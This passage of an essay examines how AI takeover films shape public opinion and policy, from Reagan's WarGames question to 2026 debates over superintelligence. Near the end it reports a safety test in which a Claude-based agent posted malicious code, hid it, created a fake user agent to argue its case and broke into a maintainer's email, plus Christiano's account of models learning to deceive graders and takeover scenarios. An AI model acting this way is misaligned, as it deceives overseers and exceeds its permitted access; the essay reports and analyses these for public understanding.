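A sentence or a picture is a poor test of how a whole film affects viewers. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his robot carer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which doesn't involve robots, is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine.

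The students who watched *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a robot carer could do, scoring a full point higher than the others on a five-point scale. The gap was almost as large about 16 days later. But they were not clearly more willing to use such a robot. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 later, and with so few students, the true effect could be anything from a modest fall to a substantial rise.

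Appel and colleagues also report an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of robot carers tended to feel that such robots fitted their own principles, and students who felt this way were more willing to use one. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the films. The later steps are correlations, which could have arisen because some students already liked robots.

The experiment supports part of Vicsek and Pinter's explanation for the imagination gap. A film can leave people with a clear picture of a future technology for at least two weeks, even if the technology is helpful. The experiment can't show whether a frightening film would make people afraid, because Frank's robot is friendly. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about dangerous technology and human hubris might have had more negative results.

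Rapp and colleagues put information into either a fantastic story or a more ordinary one. Readers of the fantastic story used the information to answer questions about the real world, but less often than readers of the ordinary story did. Audiences may therefore treat a film about time-travelling robots with more caution than a realistic drama.

### What short experiments miss

Nobody in these experiments watched a complete takeover film, or dozens of them over many years. Small effects could add up or fade, and an experiment with a single exposure can't show which. Suppose each film about a hostile machine lowers a viewer's support for AI by 0.02 points on the scale from 0 to 4, far too little for an experiment like Bingaman and colleagues' to detect. If the effect never fades, fifty such films lower support by one point, about twice the gap between the most and least supportive groups in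 that experiment. If nine-tenths of each film's effect fades before the next one, the total reduction never gets much above 0.02 points.

Researchers would have to question people again after months or years to find out which is closer to the truth. Appel and colleagues waited two weeks. Brewer and colleagues waited about six months but did not control what people watched.

The comparison groups are a problem too, because nearly everyone in them already knew about killer robots. A small effect could mean that the films have little influence, or that they had most of it long before the experiment began. Short experiments can also exaggerate the effect, because someone who has just read five headlines about an AI catastrophe may guess the purpose of the next question, and has had no time to forget the headlines or hear anyone disagree with them.

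Like the polls, most of these experiments measured something broader than belief in a sudden turn, such as support for AI research, opposition to autonomous weapons or belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. A better experiment would show some people *Terminator 2* and others an unrelated thriller, then ask them months later whether they expect each part of the storyline to happen. The film might lead viewers to expect machines to turn on humanity without warning, but not make them less willing to fund AI research. Questions about their general support for AI wouldn't detect that change.

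## How researchers, officials and campaigners use the storyline

A film that hardly changes the average viewer's opinion could still matter a lot if it impresses a president. Historians and journalists have described several cases in which fiction seems to have influenced someone with power. A convincing case needs evidence that the official saw the film, that it affected what the official did next, and that the government would not have done the same thing anyway. Screening lists and eyewitnesses can establish what an official watched and said, but seldom what would have happened without the film.

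### Reagan and WarGames

*WarGames* (1983) is about a teenager who breaks into a computer at the American missile command, thinks he is playing a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. A list from the Reagan Library shows that President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, Reagan couldn't stop thinking about the film *WarGames* after he watched it. Four days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles and arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and sixteen members of Congress. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Kaplan writes that the question set off a string of memos, studies and meetings that led to National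 Security Decision Directive 145, an early national policy on computer security, which Reagan signed in September 1984.

Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, watched *WarGames* with the Reagans. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, he recalls that everyone was quiet afterwards until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. He agrees that the film stayed on the president's mind "a bit". He denies that films shaped Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons, but doesn't address computer security.

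The link between the question and the directive is less certain. An early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA cover note dated 7 September. According to the note, a National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, nearly twelve weeks after Reagan's question. That timing fits Kaplan's account, but it would also fit a routine update, and the note mentions neither the film nor the question. If the film had any influence, it was most likely on the decision to include computers, which according to the note significantly changed the policy's scope.

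The signed directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives a technical reason for including computers, which is that the old distinction between telecommunications and computing was disappearing. In GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), congressional auditors testified that the directive broadly matched the recommendations in a House subcommittee's earlier report on computer security. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports, however, that members of Congress saw clips from the film at hearings on hacking.

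The warning in *WarGames* came from Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, who had written in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network. The chief scientist of the Pentagon's network, the forerunner of the internet, begged not to have to deal with security yet. When the screenwriters later asked Ware whether a teenager could dial into a military computer, he told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home. One of the writers, Lawrence Lasker, had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged the Camp David screening, where the president saw the film sixteen years after Ware's warning.

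There is strong evidence that *WarGames* prompted Reagan's question and fairly good evidence that the question hastened the directive. There is only weak evidence that the directive would not have been issued without the film, because specialists already knew about the problem and officials had a 1977 policy to update.

The takeover storyline did not cause the directive, even if the film did. The military computer in *WarGames* is an AI, and it comes close to starting a nuclear war. But Reagan asked about the break-in, and his directive names foreign states, terrorists and criminals as the threats. General James Hartinger, who met the writers, liked a different message in the script, that people should stay involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. The hacker David Scott Lewis, who advised on the film, told MEL Magazine that Reagan's reforms achieved this, but the released text of the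 directive contains no rule requiring it.

### Biden and Mission: Impossible

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. President Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, before signing an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Reed told Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, that "if he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", the president "saw plenty more to worry about". Within two days of the signing, Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order.

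Reed's remark doesn't support that, because it implies that Biden was already worried. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings that would explain why. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how a program could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. In June he told a group of campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed to brief him.

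The dates also make it less likely that the film led to the executive order. On 21 July, only nine days after the film reached American cinemas, the administration announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that it was developing the order.

Most of the order, including its sections on privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and workers, has little to do with the film's plot. Boak and O'Brien trace its provisions on labelling AI-generated material to the fake images and voices. The order also requires leading developers to share safety test results with the government, which might help to catch something like the Entity but would be just as useful against a model that helps criminals. The film may well have made Biden more uneasy, but there is hardly any evidence that it changed what he signed.

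There is better evidence of influence for another of Reagan's policies, the plan for a missile shield that critics nicknamed "Star Wars". New America reports that his 1983 speech announcing the plan used language from reports by an advisory council led by two science fiction writers, Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. Borrowed wording is stronger evidence than a remark after a screening, but it doesn't establish that a novel persuaded Reagan, because Niven and Pournelle were acting as advisers. His diary is also inconclusive about policy. In a 1983 entry, he wrote that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, had "left me greatly depressed", which is first-hand evidence of his mood but doesn't show that the film changed his policy.

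### Terminators in military debates

Some American defence officials use *The Terminator* as shorthand for different problems. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) quotes General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, on the "Terminator conundrum", as he called it in 2016. Selva asked what happens when a machine with artificial intelligence can kill people, and how anyone would know what was in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, wondered how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make faster decisions, even bad ones.

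Selva's question is a reason to hesitate before building such weapons, but Work's could easily become a reason to build them first. Only Selva's comes close to the takeover storyline, because Work's Terminators are dangerous for obeying a rival government. In that respect they resemble the Terminators in the films, which also do what their programmers want.

Other officials treat science fiction as an association the military has to overcome. General John Shanahan told Congress that nobody would believe in military AI without seeing it work, and that people had to accept it as "real and not just science fiction". He used the phrase to mean technology that doesn't work yet, not machines that rebel.

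Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators draws attention away from duller systems that already affect who lives and dies. The technology company Palantir, for example, has said that its software informs targeting decisions in Ukraine. Such a program has no intentions of its own and may only sort data and suggest targets, but an error in it could still kill the wrong people.

These quotations illustrate how officials talk, but they are poor evidence that the films changed anyone's mind. Selva and Work could have reached their views by studying weapons and then picked a film that everybody knew. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner explains the habit by suggesting that people judge a new problem by the examples that come to mind most easily, and history has very few examples of a new technology threatening everyone. Drezner is surprised that people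 don't mention *The Terminator* more often.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have similarly drawn on fiction by calling the weapons "killer robots". The name seems to matter less than either side thinks, since it made no overall difference to people's opinions in Young and Carpenter's survey experiment.

### A warning and an insult

James Cameron presents his films as a warning. When Canada's CTV News asked him about AI in 2023, he said he had warned people in 1984 and they hadn't listened. He then described the danger of an arms race in which each country builds AI weapons because it expects its rivals to. This scenario is closer to Work's question than to Skynet becoming self-aware.

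Organisations whose work is to warn about AI are often less keen on the comparison. The Future of Life Institute, which complained that every article about its work featured a Terminator, objects that the picture gives the wrong cause for the danger, not that it exaggerates it. Emilia Javorsky told Scientific American that people imagine a powerful AI with a "Machiavellian soul", but that real systems are not malevolent.

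The institute has responded by sponsoring more fiction. It has run a competition to imagine futures in which AI turns out well and has helped fund another for television scripts about fair uses of AI. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," Javorsky said. In one future from the first competition, a central AI shares out the world's goods fairly. It is meant to be hopeful, but it resembles Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which well-meaning machines run the economy and humans have quietly stopped being in charge.

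People also use the same films to dismiss warnings quickly. Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the people working on AI safety into those with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and those "who saw Terminator too many times". Green is explaining why somebody might hold the belief without considering whether it is true. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who takes the risk seriously, thinks the films have damaged work on it by making it easy to dismiss. She said on a podcast in 2021 that people who hear "AI risk" and picture robots with a deep loathing for humanity and a lone time traveller will of course find it ridiculous.

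### Whether resemblance to a film matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the underlying mistake in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, people often asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the films were prophecies, but they reasoned from them as if they were past events. Historians can learn from revolutions because they really happened, but a screenwriter chooses how a film turns out, so a thousand films about hostile machines provide no more evidence about real ones than a single film does. Films also narrow the imagination. AI could develop in an enormous number of ways, and a viewer who starts from Skynet will probably consider only futures fairly close to it.

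In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose members often work on such risks, a writer using the name skluug instead criticises experts who keep insisting that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*. Skluug says the case for concern is that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. The same two ideas make the films plausible enough to enjoy. Skluug argues that someone who denies any resemblance and then describes machines wiping out humanity will confuse the audience or seem to be hiding something.

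According to the post, the experts also get the film wrong. In a 2018 interview, Yudkowsky said that no one serious expected computers to develop a spontaneous desire to do "un-nice things to humans". But Skynet has no such desire in Reese's speech or the second film's account. It attacks people because it sees them as a threat, much as the theory of instrumental convergence would predict.

Avoiding the comparison can also distort the research. Vox published an article arguing that an AI disaster would be creepier than *The Terminator*, based partly on a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. The article took this to mean influence over people through persuasion. Christiano confirmed that he had meant something broader, with control of the military as a central example. He wasn't sure whether the misreading had led to the article's angle or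 resulted from it.

Yudkowsky's essay and skluug's post are compatible, because the essay is about what counts as evidence for a forecast and the post is about how to describe one. Skluug is right that the films and the research arguments share an outcome and, in Skynet's case, something like a motive. But the films and the arguments differ over how the trouble starts. In Reese's version, a system that people trusted "got smart" and then turned on them, whereas in most of the research arguments the system had the wrong goal all along. A listener who hears that AI risk is like *The Terminator* will understand what is at stake, but may watch for a machine to become self-aware and ignore one that has learned to cheat on its tests.

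If films are no guide to the future, a forecast is no less likely to be right because it resembles one. Suppose a forecast has a 10% chance of being right, and film-makers have depicted 30% of both the futures that will happen and those that won't. Learning that a film has depicted this forecast leaves its chance at 10%. If screenwriters consult enough people like Willis Ware, they might depict 40% of the futures that will happen and still 30% of those that won't, which would raise the chance to about 13%. Resemblance would lower the chance only if film-makers were more likely to depict futures that won't happen.

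Resemblance to a film counts against a forecast to some extent, because film plots often depend on coincidences, narrow escapes and time machines. Each such detail is one more thing that has to come true, so a forecast that copied a whole film would deserve little belief. The basic idea that people might lose control of powerful machines requires none of those details. When President Reagan asked whether someone could break into military computers as a teenager does in the film *WarGames*, General John Vessey consulted someone who knew about the computers rather than dismissing the question as fiction.

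Similarly, the philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, connects public support for tracking asteroids to the 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. David Kirby, who studies science in the cinema, told MEL Magazine that advisers on those films wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking impacts seriously. The films can't be the whole explanation, since astronomers had recently watched a comet strike Jupiter. Still, it would have been foolish to stop looking for asteroids because films had shown one threatening Earth.

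### The reasons people gave in 2026

Public argument about AI takeover became much more prominent in 2026, which makes it possible to check how much of it depends on the storyline. One of the starkest warnings came from Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He gave three lectures in Toronto in November at the invitation of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

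*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarises Christiano's explanation. In ordinary training, developers reward a model for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people. While the model is weak, doing the job properly may be the best way to score well. As it becomes more capable, deceiving the grader can become a better way. The model then behaves differently in pursuit of the same goal, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

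He illustrated this with a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, given a difficult challenge, posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the people who maintained the code got in its way, it hid what it had done. It created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable, and it broke into a maintainer's email. Like HAL, the agent deceived people and worked against them to finish a task it had been given, and nothing in the account suggests that it wanted to rule them.

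Christiano does expect abilities to grow very quickly. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. He thinks better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. These figures are one expert's judgement, and the Claude test supports them only in part. The test is good evidence that a model will deceive people to reach a goal, but it doesn't measure how likely such a model is to defeat a government.

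The takeover he describes is also unlike those in films. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), the system recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

President Donald Trump, by contrast, rejected a film-like version of such fears in September. In a post quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said it was a hoax that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He compared the fears to warnings about climate change. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he also described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Ruling out marching robots does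 not answer Christiano's point about grading.

Trump's tone later softened. Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). His concern about falling behind China resembles Work's worry about rivals with Terminators, though it doesn't involve robots.

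Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

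The table compares Christiano's warning, the fear that Trump mocked and the Act with the four claims in the takeover storyline.

| | Threshold | Change of motives | Domination | Quick, successful takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's warning | Rapid growth, but no awakening | No; training rewards the wrong thing | As a means to other goals | Yes, perhaps within three years |
| The fear Trump mocked | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes; AI "is going to take over" | Successful; speed not mentioned |
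| The Act | Yes, a legal limit on ability | Not required | Not required | Not required |

None of the three depends on a machine suddenly waking up. The Act comes closest to having a threshold, but it is meant to stop developers before they reach a certain level of ability, regardless of the goals a machine at that level would have. A law against awakening would be much harder to enforce, because there is no agreed test for it. Even a limit on ability is hard to define. Reason complains that the Act's list of precursor traits would make some existing AI illegal. If so, developers are already building systems with some of the traits that the Act treats as steps towards superintelligence, and are moving towards it a few traits at a time.
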